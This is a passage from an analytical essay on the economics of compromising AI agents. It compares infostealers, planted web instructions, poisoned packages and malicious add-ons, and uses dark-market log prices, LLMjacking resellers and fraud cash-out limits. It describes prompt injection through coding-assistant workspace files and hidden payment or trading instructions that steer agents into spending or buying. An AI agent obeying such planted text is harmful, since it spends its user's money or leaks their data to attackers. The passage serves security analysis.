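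A useful agent also cost the infostealer operator $50, if we count its full share of the campaign's cost. But he can sell the passwords in his other logs, while injection earns nothing from the 7,920 agents that ignored the planted text or the 72 that obeyed it but could do little. Injection would have to cost far less than $50 per useful agent for him to switch.

### Poisoned packages

Programmers rarely write all their own code. They install packages, pieces of software that other people publish in public libraries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Whoever gets control of a popular package can add malicious code to the next version, and every computer that installs that version will run it. Once the attacker has done this, each additional victim takes almost no extra work.

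TeamPCP is the best-documented gang to combine this with attacks on AI agents. According to Google's threat intelligence group, as reported in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), TeamPCP carried out a series of large attacks on npm, PyPI and Docker Hub, a library of ready-to-run software. After getting in, TeamPCP installs malware that steals credentials and targets AI coding assistants. It then sells the access or works with gangs that use ransomware or threaten to publish stolen data.

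TeamPCP has changed its tools quickly. Google found it using SANDCLOCK, a Linux program that stole cloud and developer credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, in March and April 2026. From April the gang also used a successor called DUSTMAKER, which runs on several operating systems and works best in the automated systems that companies use to build and release software. Google told The Hacker News that DUSTMAKER added two techniques. It poisons the workspaces of AI assistants and uses prompt injection to avoid detection.

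A coding assistant works inside a project folder and usually takes guidance from files it finds there. Malware that changes those files can steer the assistant whenever a developer opens the project, perhaps long after the developer has removed the malware. Injection is much easier this way than on the open web, because the attacker doesn't have to lure an agent to a page and the assistant already looks in these files for its owner's instructions. The web tests above provide little evidence of how often this works.

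TeamPCP's behaviour only partly fits the idea of the work-averse attacker. It adopted injection within weeks, when most thieves had ignored the technique. But by then it had already broken into the victim's computer with an older technique, so adding injection took little effort.

Suppose a gang spends $20,000 worth of labour on taking over a package. Ten thousand computers install the poisoned version before somebody notices and removes it, and one in twenty gives up credentials worth having. The gang gets 500 useful compromises at $40 each. If somebody removes the package after only 500 installations, the gang gets 25 compromises at $800 each. The speed of detection matters as much here as how often the model follows malicious instructions does in attacks through web pages. A successful attack also makes the next one cheaper, because some of the credentials stolen from developers may let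 the gang publish new versions of their packages.

These victims are also worth more than average, because a developer's computer often holds keys to an employer's systems. A mass infostealer campaign reaches such people only by luck. Ruth has never knowingly installed a package, but an attacker could reach her through an agent add-on. Add-ons are bundles of instructions, and sometimes code, that teach an agent a new task, and she might well install one that sends invoices. A malicious add-on would have similar economics to a poisoned package. It would also avoid the problem of getting the agent to obey, because Ruth has told her agent to use it. The attacker still has to persuade people to install it, as he would with any fake download, and the add-on store may remove it within hours.

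### The cheapest route, and what could displace it

| Route | What the attacker pays for | What limits him | Cost per useful compromise in the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infostealer | Rental and spreading | People have to run the file | $50, or almost nothing if the campaign pays for itself through passwords |
| Planted instructions | Writing, testing and attracting agents | Agents have to visit, obey and have valuable permissions | $500 for a thousand paid visits, $50 for 8,000 free ones |
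| Poisoned package | Skilled labour, once | Somebody notices and removes it | $40 if 10,000 computers install it, $800 if 500 do |

An infostealer is almost certainly the cheapest way now to compromise ordinary people's agents in bulk. Its advantage doesn't depend on the invented prices, because the operator has already paid for the infection before he takes the agent's files. For reaching developers and their employers, a poisoned package can be cheaper per useful victim, and TeamPCP's repeated campaigns suggest that this method is profitable. Planted web instructions rank last for theft, which fits what people have put on the web, where 13 of 15,387 injections were meant to steal data.

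Agents have made breaking in cheaper in a limited sense. Thieves who already break into computers can now gain access to the agents on them at almost no extra cost. But for most criminals, steering an agent through what it reads still costs more than older ways of breaking in.

The ranking could change if agents became useful to hijack faster than they became hard to fool. Suppose half of all agents could spend money or send files without asking, and 1% of them obeyed a planted instruction. An attacker would then need 1,600 free visits to bring the cost down to $50, compared with 8,000 if one agent in ten could act without asking. A reliable method for fooling one popular product would have the same effect, since the attacker could practise on his own copy and then use the method against all of the product's users.

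Infostealers could also become less effective. Products such as Muse, which run in the cloud, leave less on the user's disk to copy, so the thief has to steal the login, which may expire, or steer the agent from outside. If most agents moved to the cloud, infostealers would be a weaker alternative to injection, and even criminals who avoid extra work would have a reason to learn it. An early sign would be a rise in theft attempts in the web archives from about a dozen to several hundred, with the same few texts appearing on many unrelated sites.

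## What a stolen computer sells for, and what an agent on it adds

An operator whose infostealer is already on Ruth's laptop can take her agent's files at almost no extra cost. Whether he profits from them depends on what a buyer will pay for a log that contains them. Researchers have collected log prices from criminal markets for years, so we can estimate what her laptop was worth to a thief before she installed the agent.

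### Five dollars for a computer

*Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023) traces stolen data from infected computers to the shops that sell it. The researchers gathered 245 collections of logs that criminals put online in 2019 and 2020, with data on 1.8 million victims. They also copied about half a million listings from Genesis Market, which sold access to infected computers until the FBI seized its domain in 2023, and 33,896 pages from Database Market, which sells single accounts such as PayPal and Spotify logins. Database Market's advertisements have no standard format, so the researchers checked 599 of the pages by hand before extracting prices.

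Genesis sold passwords along with a browser plugin that loaded the victim's cookies and made the buyer's browser look like the victim's, so that websites would treat the buyer as a customer returning on the usual computer. Sellers asked between $1 and $20 for 91% of the computers listed, with a median of $5 and a maximum of $350. Single accounts on Database Market had a higher median price than whole computers on Genesis, at $7, and 91% cost between $1 and $30.

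The average Genesis listing contained logins for 48 services, so a buyer who paid $5 got each one for about ten cents. If he could sell all 48 at $7 each, he would turn $5 into $336. Any criminal could do this calculation, yet sellers kept asking about $5, so most of the accounts in a log must be close to worthless. Some are for websites that nobody else wants to log in to, and some have wrong passwords because infostealers also save mistyped ones. Somebody has to test them all, and the price of a single account probably covers that work.

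Sellers seem to set prices largely by counting. Nurmi and colleagues fitted a straight line to the Genesis listings and got

price = $6.26 + $0.05 × number of services

On this formula, a computer with 48 logins costs $8.66, which is above the median price because a few expensive listings raise the fitted line. A hundred more logins add $5. The victim's country made no difference to the price.

### How many logs repay a licence

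The same study puts the rent for an infostealer at $125 to $200 a month, which an operator can cover by selling 25 to 40 logs at $5 each. Sophos' *The growing threat from infostealers* gives a wider range, from $50 to more than $1,000 a month, or 10 to more than 200 logs at the same price.

He also has to spread the malware. Sending a million spam emails costs $100 to $500, and a list of a million addresses costs $25 to $50, according to prices that Nurmi and colleagues took from research published in 2011. An operator who rents the malware for a month and sends one mailing spends $250 to $750 in total, and has to sell 50 to 150 logs to break even. If one recipient in 10,000 infects a computer, as in the invented mailing earlier, he has 100 logs to sell. They bring in $500 if they all sell, so before the market's commission he makes $250 at the low end of the costs and loses $250 at the high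 end.

Newcomers no longer need to pay rent for malware. *From Stealers to Systems*, a study by Boyton and Sancho for the security company Trend Micro, describes gangs that lend it out free and take a share of the proceeds. One of them, the CLR Team, advertised for partners in October 2025 and let them keep 85%. It gave them malware, a web page to spread it from and a panel to track their infections. More than 150 people used the scheme and collected over 30,000 logs in six months, or about 200 each. If every log sold for $5, the average partner would have kept $850 over that period. Some did much better, since 5% of the users ran bursts that infected more than 200 people in under three days.

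This arrangement removes most of the fixed cost F from the partner's profit condition. He can quit after two weeks, and 77% of the users ran campaigns of 4 to 14 days. More people can also afford to produce logs, which lowers the price of a log.

### Which logs find a buyer

Many logs never sell, so asking prices don't show what sellers earn. Campobasso and Allodi (2023), in *Know Your Cybercriminal*, inferred sales from listings on an invitation-only Russian market over 161 days in the first half of 2021. The market sold each stolen profile, its version of a log, to one buyer and then took down the listing, so a profile that disappeared and did not come back had almost certainly sold.

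The market banned accounts that seemed automated, so the researchers spread the work over six accounts. Three recorded a quarter of each day's new listings, and the other three checked over the next six days which of these were still there. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the missing data for days when they couldn't reach the market. They call the market IMPaaS.ru, a pseudonym. Their description closely fits Genesis, including the top price of $350, so the two studies may have covered the same market.

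Of the 11,357 profiles tracked, 1,193 (10.5%) sold within a day. The chance of a sale fell sharply after the first day and was negligible after the sixth. Extrapolating to the whole market gives an estimate of about 98,000 profiles listed and 20,000 to 28,000 sold, for a total of $540,000 to $715,000. That averages 124 to 174 sales and roughly $3,400 to $4,400 a day, with up to about 700 sales on the busiest days.

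Sold profiles cost an average of $25.96, more than the average asking price of $21.32, so buyers were not simply taking the cheapest. That asking price is well above the Genesis median, perhaps because this study counted only profiles listed in the previous day. Profiles of North Americans made up 12% of the supply and 35% of the sales, while profiles of Europeans made up 62% of the supply and 44% of the sales. Buyers paid a median of $21 for a North American profile. They chose the cheaper European ones, paying a median of $7 when the median asking price was $15.

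This can still be consistent with the finding that country had no effect on Genesis prices, if sellers price by the number of logins while buyers care more about who the victim is. American profiles also held more logins, 27 on average against 20 for European ones, which would raise their asking prices without any premium for nationality.

Campobasso and Allodi then modelled which features made a profile more likely to sell. Their model explains only 28% of the variation. Of the explained variation, the type of browser and its cookies account for about 40%, the operating system for 17%, the wealth of the victim's country for 9%, the mix of logins for 6% and the price for 3%. Buyers avoided old versions of Windows. They also preferred profiles with many Chrome cookies, possibly because the market's own plugin ran on Chrome.

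They think buyers want a profile that will work, from somebody likely to have money, and don't need many ways to reach that money. Most profiles already contain enough logins. If that still holds, an agent's access tokens are worth little to a buyer when they lead to accounts he could already open.

### Why an asking price is not a profit

Dividing the market's estimated revenue by all the profiles it listed, sold or not, gives $5.50 to $7.30 per profile. This is v in the profit condition, and the market and its suppliers still have to share it. Using the average asking price instead would overestimate revenue per profile three- to fourfold.

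Unsold logs also raise the number of computers an operator must infect to cover the licence. If a log is priced at $5 and only one in five sells, each infected computer brings in $1 on average. The operator then has to infect 125 to 200 computers a month to cover the licence, compared with 25 to 40 if every log sold.

Cheating lowers prices further, because a buyer can't sue over worthless goods. SC Media's *Underground services offer targeted credential searches from infostealer data* reports on a study by the security company Flare of 470 forum posts from January 2025 to June 2026. Sellers in the posts offer to search their collections of logs for the logins a customer wants. Customers complained that the results fell short of what was advertised and that some of the data was invalid. A buyer who expects half his purchases to be useless will pay at most half of what a good one is worth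 to him.

Herley and Florêncio made a general argument of this kind in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009). Cheats add a cost to every deal in an open criminal market, so capable criminals prefer partners they know. The goods left on open sale are mostly easy to steal and hard to turn into money. One Database Market listing from 2022 offered an account with $9,500 of available credit for $30, presumably because the seller had no easy way to spend the credit.

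Infostealer operators may also keep the best logs for themselves. When police disrupted the Rhadamanthys infostealer in November 2025, they suggested that its operator had been taking the more valuable logs from his own customers. Boyton and Sancho think the resulting distrust helped keep Rhadamanthys from recovering quickly. If the practice is common, open-market prices understate what the few best computers are worth, because their logs have already been taken. Those prices still overstate what an average computer earns, since they leave out the logs that go unsold.

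Markets try to limit cheating. *Inside Russian Market* (2025), by the security company Rapid7, describes a site called Russian Market where buyers rate sellers and the ratings feed into a public score. One of the site's three biggest sellers since 2021 had no logs on sale when Rapid7 wrote the report, probably because the administrators had banned or removed him.

### Prices in 2025 and 2026

Russian Market was the leading shop for logs in the first half of 2025, with about 30,000 new ones a month. The usual price was around $10, whoever the seller was. Prices there have historically ranged from $1 to $100, depending on the victim's location, the quality of the browser sessions and whether the logins still worked.

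A newer shop sells logs for as little as 25 cents. *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* (Markovic, 2026) reports that each log comes with an AI-written description of who appears to own the computer, where that person works and which accounts are worth buying. Customers can search the descriptions in plain language, for example to find a way into a healthcare company's network. One $10 listing was for a log from a computer at a Canadian eye clinic, probably the one on the front desk, with 11 saved passwords and 574 cookies.

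Hudson Rock found this shop and matched several of its logs to infections in its own records, some less than a day old. So the stolen data is real, but the company has not confirmed any completed purchase or verified the operator's claim to hold tens of millions of logs.

| When | Market | Product | Price | Asked or paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | Genesis Market | Whole computer | Median $5 | Asked |
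| 2021 | IMPaaS.ru | Whole computer | Average $21.32 | Asked |
| 2021 | IMPaaS.ru | Whole computer | Average $25.96 | Paid |
| 2021–2022 | Database Market | Single account | Median $7 | Asked |
| First half of 2025 | Russian Market | Whole computer | About $10 | Asked |
| November 2026 | Unnamed, with AI descriptions | Whole computer | From $0.25; clinic computer $10 | Asked |

These figures come from different markets with different stock, so they don't show whether prices have risen or fallen. Boyton and Sancho believe that a glut of logs is driving prices down. Stolen passwords fail more often now that many services ask for a second login check, so buyers increasingly want live sessions and information about the victim. But Bulgakov (2026), in *Теневая бухгалтерия*, a column in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, reports that fresh data on Russians in infostealer logs rose 13% in price, and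 attributes the rise to demand for identity verification. So a rise in log prices after agents became popular would not be enough to show that agents caused it.

Herley's figure of 10 to 18 cents for an infected computer is far below any of the typical prices in the table, although a log is a different product. Even so, a criminal can buy everything an infostealer took from an ordinary person's computer for about the price of lunch.

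### Which infostealers collect agent files, and what they find

Rubín's team at Gen Digital studied the lists of files that infostealers collect. Amatera looks for the files of two coding assistants, Cline and Continue, and Remus looks for those of Claude, Cursor and OpenCode. CallbackBeaver, a newer infostealer, has added Cursor and Claude. At least five less common infostealers also collect agent data, and Djinn collects the files of several assistants on Apple computers. During the research, Rubín saw agent files added to another infostealer's rules almost every day. The Aoki versions that Coker reported in October came later.

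Over three months, Gen's security software recognised Amatera and Remus on the computers of tens of thousands of customers. Rubín warns that these detections are not successful infections and that some customers may be in both groups. The figures also don't show how many of those customers had an agent. Rubín reports more than 5,000 samples of CallbackBeaver in a month, but a sample is a distinct copy of the malware, and criminals make many copies to get past security software. For scale, Gen detected infostealers of every kind on the computers of more than 3.3 million customers in the first half of 2026.

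Along with access tokens, tool keys and transcripts, an agent's files may hold a refresh token, which can sometimes fetch new access tokens after the old ones expire. Account records may show the type of subscription, whether the bill is paid and how much use the plan allows, which helps a thief pick out AI accounts worth reselling. (Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, found illicit access on offer at 70% to 90% below the normal price.)

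In February 2026, Hudson Rock reported the theft of files from OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. The malware that stole them was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer that has been around since 2018, according to The Hacker News.

Besides the gateway token, the main settings file contained the owner's email address and the location of the agent's working folder. A thief could use the stolen private key to sign messages as the victim's device, which might get him past checks that accept only known devices. The agent had a file of standing instructions to be bold about internal actions such as reading and organising. Hudson Rock thought the memory files probably held daily notes, private messages and calendar entries, but it did not report finding any particular secret in them.

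An outsider can use the gateway token only if the agent is open to the internet, which was a common mistake at the time. The Hacker News reported that SecurityScorecard, a company that scans the internet for weaknesses, had found hundreds of thousands of exposed OpenClaw installations. It is unknown whether this victim's was among them, and nobody has said whether the log sold or for how much.

### What the thief already had

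Ruth's log was worth something before she had an agent, so the agent adds value only if it provides access or information that the rest of the log doesn't. Here is how her files compare, assuming her calendar and webmail share a login.

| In the agent's files | What the browser data already gave | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar token | The webmail login opens the same calendar | Little, unless the token outlasts the browser session |
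| WhatsApp credentials | Nothing, if she uses WhatsApp only on her phone | Her messages, and perhaps the ability to write as her |
| Key to the AI service | A login cookie, if she also uses the service in her browser | A key that software can use directly, at her expense |
| Gateway token | Nothing | Control of the agent, if it accepts outside connections |
| Memory and transcripts | Much of the same information, scattered through her email | A short, sorted version, and any secrets she pasted in |

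The table omits her bank and shops because the agent reaches them through her browser, and the thief gets the browser's cookies for those sites whether or not she has an agent.

Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* allows a rough check on real logs. Okta, which sells login systems to companies, analysed a batch of logs that criminals released free on Telegram on 2 August 2026, covering 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. It counted how many of the browser cookies that keep people signed in had not yet expired on the day of the release.

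| Service | Computers with login cookies | Share of all computers | Cookies found | Not yet expired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4,144 | 71% | 9,829 | 9,213 |
| Microsoft | 1,753 | 30% | 2,491 | 1,763 |
| Anthropic | 404 | 6.9% | 561 | 164 |
| Cursor | 26 | 0.4% | 32 | 16 |

Okta concludes that most of the computers held AI-related logins, but that depends on counting Google logins as AI-related. A single Google login covers all the company's services, so Google cookies show mainly that people use Gmail or YouTube. Anthropic cookies better indicate how many victims used a dedicated AI service.

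Okta also searched for API keys, which let software use a paid service directly. It found 24 that still worked, for Google's Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, or about one for every 245 computers. A thief looking for AI accounts in this batch would have found far more through ordinary cookies, a method that already worked before anyone installed an agent.

Free logs may not be representative, though, because sellers release them to attract subscribers and probably keep the best ones back. The malware that collected this batch may also not have searched agents' folders, in which case the count would exclude the keys there.

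Another dataset also suggests that AI keys are a small share of what infostealers steal. Wiz counted the secrets they had taken, and IntelFusions reports that keys for AI platforms, mostly OpenAI, made up about 5%. Keys for Amazon's cloud service made up 46%, and those for Google's cloud 13%. A developer's agent may well hold a copy of a cloud key, but the developer's other tools often keep the same key on the same disk.

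The case that an agent gives a thief new information is slightly stronger than the case that it gives new access. Ruth can replace every token and password after an infection, but she can't take back the notes on her pupils' parents. The notes keep whatever value they have for months, while a quarter of the Microsoft cookies and most of the Anthropic ones in Okta's batch had expired when the batch came out.

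Browser data also reveals a good deal about a person. Okta examined 44,791 tokens of one common type and found a name, phone number or email address in plain text in 17.7% of them. The shop that Markovic describes accompanied the clinic computer's log of 11 passwords and 574 cookies with a description detailed enough to identify the front desk. Software that can write such descriptions for millions of logs is a cheap substitute for an agent's memory for a buyer who only wants to know which victims to look at first. The memory would be more useful for blackmail, or for writing a convincing message to a parent of one of Ruth's pupils.

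### Whether buyers pay more

No one appears to have measured whether a log with an agent on it sells for more. Rubín gives no prices, Hudson Rock describes one log without giving its price, and Okta's logs were free. The nearest figure is in TechRadar's *Hackers are selling stolen GenAI accounts on the Dark Web*, which says logs containing logins for AI services sold for around $10. That was also the ordinary price on Russian Market in 2025. But the TechRadar figure covers AI accounts rather than agents, and nobody compared those logs with otherwise similar ones.

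Some criminals seem to want AI access. Okta found a log-processing tool that can pick out session tokens for AI services, and a seller who specialises in such tokens. This suggests that buyers may pay for AI access at a later stage, when somebody extracts the tokens and sells them separately. A log could then keep its $10 price even as its contents became more useful, especially if buyers can't tell in advance whether the tokens work.

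If sellers priced an agent's connections as Genesis sellers priced logins, at five cents each, Ruth's two connected services would add ten cents to the asking price. Suppose instead that an agent doubled the price of a $10 log. The average price would then rise by $10 times the share of logs with agents. If that share were 0.4%, the share of victims in Okta's batch with Cursor cookies, the increase would be four cents. At 6.9%, the share with Anthropic cookies, it would be 69 cents. It would reach $5 only if half of all victims had an agent. Even then, if only one in five logs sold, the operator would gain an average of $1 per infection.

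An agent could also make a log more likely to sell. At the average price Campobasso and Allodi observed, about $26, a log with a one in five chance of selling is worth $5.20 to the seller on average. If buyers took an agent's folder as a sign that the owner was active online and had money, and the chance rose to two in five, the log would be worth $10.40 at the same asking price. Someone who pays a monthly subscription for an agent is probably a better target than the average victim. But buyers can already judge wealth and activity from the country, the cookies and the age of the data, so an agent's folder would help only if it added to those signs.

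Any premium for logs that contain an agent's files is hard to measure, because people who run agents on their own computers are more likely to be developers, whose logs contain more cloud keys and company logins. A simple price comparison would attribute the value of those keys and logins to the agent. A fair test would repeat Campobasso and Allodi's method on a current market, comparing logs that match in country, browser, age and number of logins and differ only in whether they contain an agent's files.

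The test would also need a lot of logs. In a sample the size of theirs, a product on 0.4% of computers would appear in about 50 profiles, and only about five would sell on the first day. At 6.9%, there would be about 780 profiles and 80 first-day sales, enough to detect a large difference but not a small one. If operators remove the best agent files before selling a log, the test would find no premium even where the files were valuable.

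Operators' behavior is weaker evidence, because adding a file path takes so little work that even a slight hope of profit justifies it. The evidence so far is consistent with little or no premium for someone like Ruth. Her log would probably sell for about $10, if it sold at all, and the buyer would pay mainly for her webmail and shop accounts. A premium is more plausible for a developer whose agent holds the computer's only copy of a key to an employer's database, since the rest of the log would not give the buyer that access.

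## Whether stolen agent access can be turned into money

Someone who buys Ruth's log for $10 may get into her webmail, bank account and agent, but he profits only if he can get more than $10 out of them and keep it. Florêncio and Herley explained long ago why this is hard with a bank account, and their reasoning is a good guide to which uses of a stolen agent might be profitable.

### Banks can take the money back

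US law limits a consumer's loss from a fraudulent electronic transfer to $50, and most banks promise to refund everything. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, infer from that promise that banks can reverse any transfer that needs only a password. If a password were enough to send money out of an account with no way to trace or reverse it, any customer could defraud her own bank by sending her savings to an account she secretly controlled, reporting a theft and collecting the refund. Banks would not promise refunds if this were easy.

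Payments that banks can't reverse, such as a Western Union transfer, required the sender to turn up in person with identification. A thief could open a bank account under a false name to receive the money, but he would have to forge documents and visit a branch with cameras, and the bank would soon freeze the account.

Thieves recruit mules, often by advertising work-from-home jobs. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief sends $9,000 from a stolen account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards the rest by an irreversible method.

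| | Before anyone notices | After the bank reverses the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief has in effect robbed the mule. If the mule can't repay the money, one of the banks is left with the debt.

Banks often get stolen money back. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from small organisations that the journalist Brian Krebs had documented. The thieves took about $5 million in total, and the banks blocked or recovered about $4 million of it. That share may not be typical, because these cases had reached a journalist.

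A thief who takes small sums still risks detection. To have an even chance of making 1,000 transfers of $10 without anyone noticing one, he needs the chance of detection to be below 0.07% for each transfer.

### More logins, the same number of mules

Most of the mules Krebs interviewed had handled a single transfer. A thief can therefore make only as many transfers as he has mules or good accounts he can get into, whichever is fewer. Suppose one stolen bank login in a hundred gives access to an account with $9,000 in it, and each mule forwards $8,100 once.

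| Stolen logins | Good accounts | Mules | Transfers | Thief receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 10 | 5 | $40,500 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 | $81,000 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 10 | 10 | $81,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 20 | $162,000 |

Going from 10,000 logins to 20,000 earns the thief nothing, while each extra mule earns him $8,100. (In practice, he might gain a little from having more accounts to choose from.) Only a thief with very few logins, like the one in the top row, should want more.

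Florêncio and Herley thought most thieves were far from the top row. Researchers who took over one network of infected computers found 8,310 bank logins in ten days, or about 300,000 a year. Using them all would take about 300,000 mules. The networking company Cisco estimated that there were as many as 10,000 stolen logins for each available mule. The prices of stolen logins also supported this view. A thief who sells access to an account for 5% of its balance leaves 95% to whoever empties it, and he probably wouldn't do that if he could empty it himself.

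The argument is fifteen years old and covers the bank accounts of US consumers. Small businesses don't get the same legal protection, so Ruth may be less safe if she keeps her fees in a business account. Criminals have also found ways to cash out that don't involve a mule's bank account. Krebs on Security (2025) describes fake shops that collect a customer's card details, then ask for the one-time code her bank has just sent. With the code, the criminals add her card to a mobile wallet and spend hundreds of dollars, often at expensive electronics stores. Somebody still has to buy and resell the goods, so labour limits this method too.

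For bank fraud, then, an agent's tokens mostly give thieves more account access, which they already have in excess. An agent could matter more if it opened a way to move money that doesn't depend on mules.

### Selling someone else's AI service

LLMjacking is such a route because the thief sells a service instead of moving the victim's money. The customers pay willingly, and Kirk describes grey-market buyers who pay in cryptocurrency. The AI company bills the victim.

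The sellers need a steady supply of keys, which thieves get from infostealers, phishing, poisoned packages and code that developers have published with a key still in it. According to Unit 42, thieves who instead get into a privileged company account can create new keys, remove spending limits and turn off alerts.

A reseller puts many stolen keys behind one gateway, a server that forwards customers' requests to the AI companies. Unit 42 calls these businesses transfer stations, and Google calls them LLM Mixers. The gateway sends each request using one of the stolen keys, hides the request's origin and charges the customer. When one key stops working, the gateway switches to another. Many resellers run open-source software written for legitimate use, so they have little to build. Their customers are often ordinary developers who want cheaper AI.

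Some groups already specialize in this trade. In about five weeks from December 2025, decoy servers set up by the security company Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions aimed at exposed AI systems. Techzine reports that three linked groups handled the steps from finding the systems to selling access to them.

The best evidence on what victims lose is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled this year. Its main figures, as quoted in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026), are more than $100,000 of fraudulent charges in a single day in some incidents, and up to $1 million in total at some organisations before they cut off the thieves.

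One reseller in the report, Jet Night, advertised unlimited use for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for similar legitimate plans. It made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left one victim with nearly $1 million in costs. Duggan (2026), in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*, notes that Google doesn't give the number of victims or their total losses, so these are large cases that Google chose to show. Unit 42 separately describes thieves who connected exposed keys to a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million before anyone stopped them.

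None of these figures measures the thief's income. If resellers sell $1 million worth of use at 70% to 90% off, the range Kirk found, they take in $100,000 to $300,000, and from that they have to pay whoever stole the keys. A flat monthly plan may bring in much less. Jet Night would collect $60,000 a month from 1,000 subscribers, however much they used.

The flat plan makes sense because the reseller doesn't pay for the usage. Heavy customers still put his access at risk, since a large bill makes the victim more likely to notice and cancel the key. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes an attacker who watched the victim's billing page while creating and deleting short-lived accounts to avoid controls.

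Victims can be slow to notice. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, says a company that has just adopted AI may assume a sudden jump in use is normal. Others aren't watching for AI use. David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, notes that in several of Google's cases the victim had never turned on the AI service, and the thieves used stolen cloud keys to switch it on.

Unit 42 says that victims have very little chance of recovering the money. They are worse off than someone whose bank login is stolen, because a bank can reverse a transfer, but nobody can return computing power that a stranger has already used.

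A thief would earn little by reselling Ruth's agent access. If she pays $20 a month for a plan with a fixed allowance, he can resell at most $20 of use a month, for which he might get $2 to $6. A company's cloud account often has no limit, so LLMjacking gives thieves more reason to attack companies and developers. In the cases where thieves switched on the service themselves, the victim did not need to have an agent.

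### Why prices can double when everything is 97% off

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in September that criminals increasingly wanted stolen AI accounts. According to Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026), Google found that average marketplace prices had more than doubled this year, with demand for accounts on Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin. Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* gives the same figure, but neither source gives a starting price.

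Later that month, Hultquist told the Financial Times that sellers were offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised the interview in *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026) and noted that the top ChatGPT and Claude plans cost up to $200 a month.

A heavily discounted price can double and still be very low. At 97% off, a $200 plan costs $6. If the price doubles to $12, the discount is still 94%. The price would have to double five times, to $192, to come close to the official price.

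The two figures also measure different things, since the 97% is the steepest discount anyone found and the doubling is in the average price. The average can rise even if no account's price changes, because sellers offer more of the expensive accounts. If a market sells nine basic accounts at $5 and one premium account at $40, the average is $8.50. If it later sells five of each at the same prices, the average is $22.50.

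Theft explains only part of the discount. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, writes that resellers also abuse free trials, route requests through companies' unprotected support chatbots, and pay with stolen cards. According to SOCRadar's *Dark Token Economy*, operators swap in a cheaper model than the buyer ordered in nearly half of calls, and keep a copy of every prompt and answer. Because AI companies close accounts they suspect of abuse, a login may stop working at any time, which makes it worth much less than a month's subscription. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the account is closed.

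If the price of stolen keys really doubled, that is modest evidence that agents make compromise more profitable. Infostealers now collect coding assistants' files, which should increase the supply of keys and lower prices. If prices rose anyway, demand has probably grown faster than supply. Agents could be one reason, since they use far more computing power than a person typing questions, which makes legitimate use expensive. But these may only be asking prices.

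Some thieves use the access themselves instead of selling it. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports on attackers who built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. These thieves save the cost of buying model access, and they don't need a money mule or a buyer.

### Agents that can pay

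Ruth's agent already orders sheet music on her card. An attacker could try to steer it into buying something from him. The security company Forcepoint has found payment instructions hidden in web pages, and one of the pages in Unit 42's earlier research was written to make an agent sign its user up for a paid plan. People have tried this, but a planted instruction earns the attacker nothing unless an agent follows it and the payment goes through.

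Even then, the attacker faces much the same problem as a thief with a bank password, who needs a mule to receive the money. The shop in effect serves as the mule, but it needs an account that can take card payments, and the company that provides the account will want to know who the attacker is. When customers dispute the charges, the company can take the money back and close the account.

The attacker in the earlier example spent $400 on an instruction and got it onto a busy page for free. If, as before, 1% of visiting agents obey it and one in ten of those can pay without asking for approval, he gets one payment for every 1,000 visits.

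| Payment | Share he keeps after disputes | Kept per payment | Payments to cover $400 | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 subscription | Half | $4.50 | 89 | 89,000 |
| $200 purchase | One in ten | $20 | 20 | 20,000 |

These figures are invented. A larger payment isn't necessarily much better for the attacker, because Ruth might overlook $9 on her statement but would almost certainly dispute $200. A spending cap or a request for confirmation would reduce the attacker's income further.

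The agent does give the attacker an advantage over someone who has only her card number. The payment comes from software she uses, perhaps at a shop where she is already logged in, so a bank's fraud checks have fewer warning signs to detect. If the agent can read her messages, it might also see the one-time codes that now stop many thieves.

Florêncio and Herley's argument about customers who rob their own bank could also apply to agents. If banks refunded every payment that a customer blamed on a hijacked agent, a dishonest customer could tell her agent to pay a friend, then claim that a web page had tricked it. The bank would have trouble telling her from an honest victim, because in both cases the customer's own agent made the payment from the customer's own account.

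Banks might refuse to refund payments made by hijacked agents. Those payments would then be harder to reverse than payments made with a stolen password, and so worth more to thieves. Or banks might refund them only when the agent's records show what it read, which would give agent makers a reason to keep good records. The banks' choice could affect thieves' income as much as any improvement in the models.

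### Agents that can trade

An attacker can profit without receiving any payment from his victims if they have agents that trade investments for them. He buys something few people trade, such as an obscure cryptocurrency, and plants false good news where trading agents will read it. The agents buy, the price rises, and he sells. This is an old fraud that normally relies on fooling people.

Suppose an asset's price is $1 and rises by one cent for every $1,000 of buying and falls by one cent for every $1,000 of selling. The attacker spends $10,000, which raises the price to $1.10. A thousand agents then read the false news, and 2% of them each spend $500. Their combined $10,000 raises the price to $1.20. When the attacker sells everything, he pushes the price back down to about $1.09 and receives about $10,900, a profit of roughly $900 before fees.

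He gains only about nine cents for every dollar the agents spend. Without the agents, he would get back exactly what he paid. If ten times as many agents acted on the news, he would make about $9,000.

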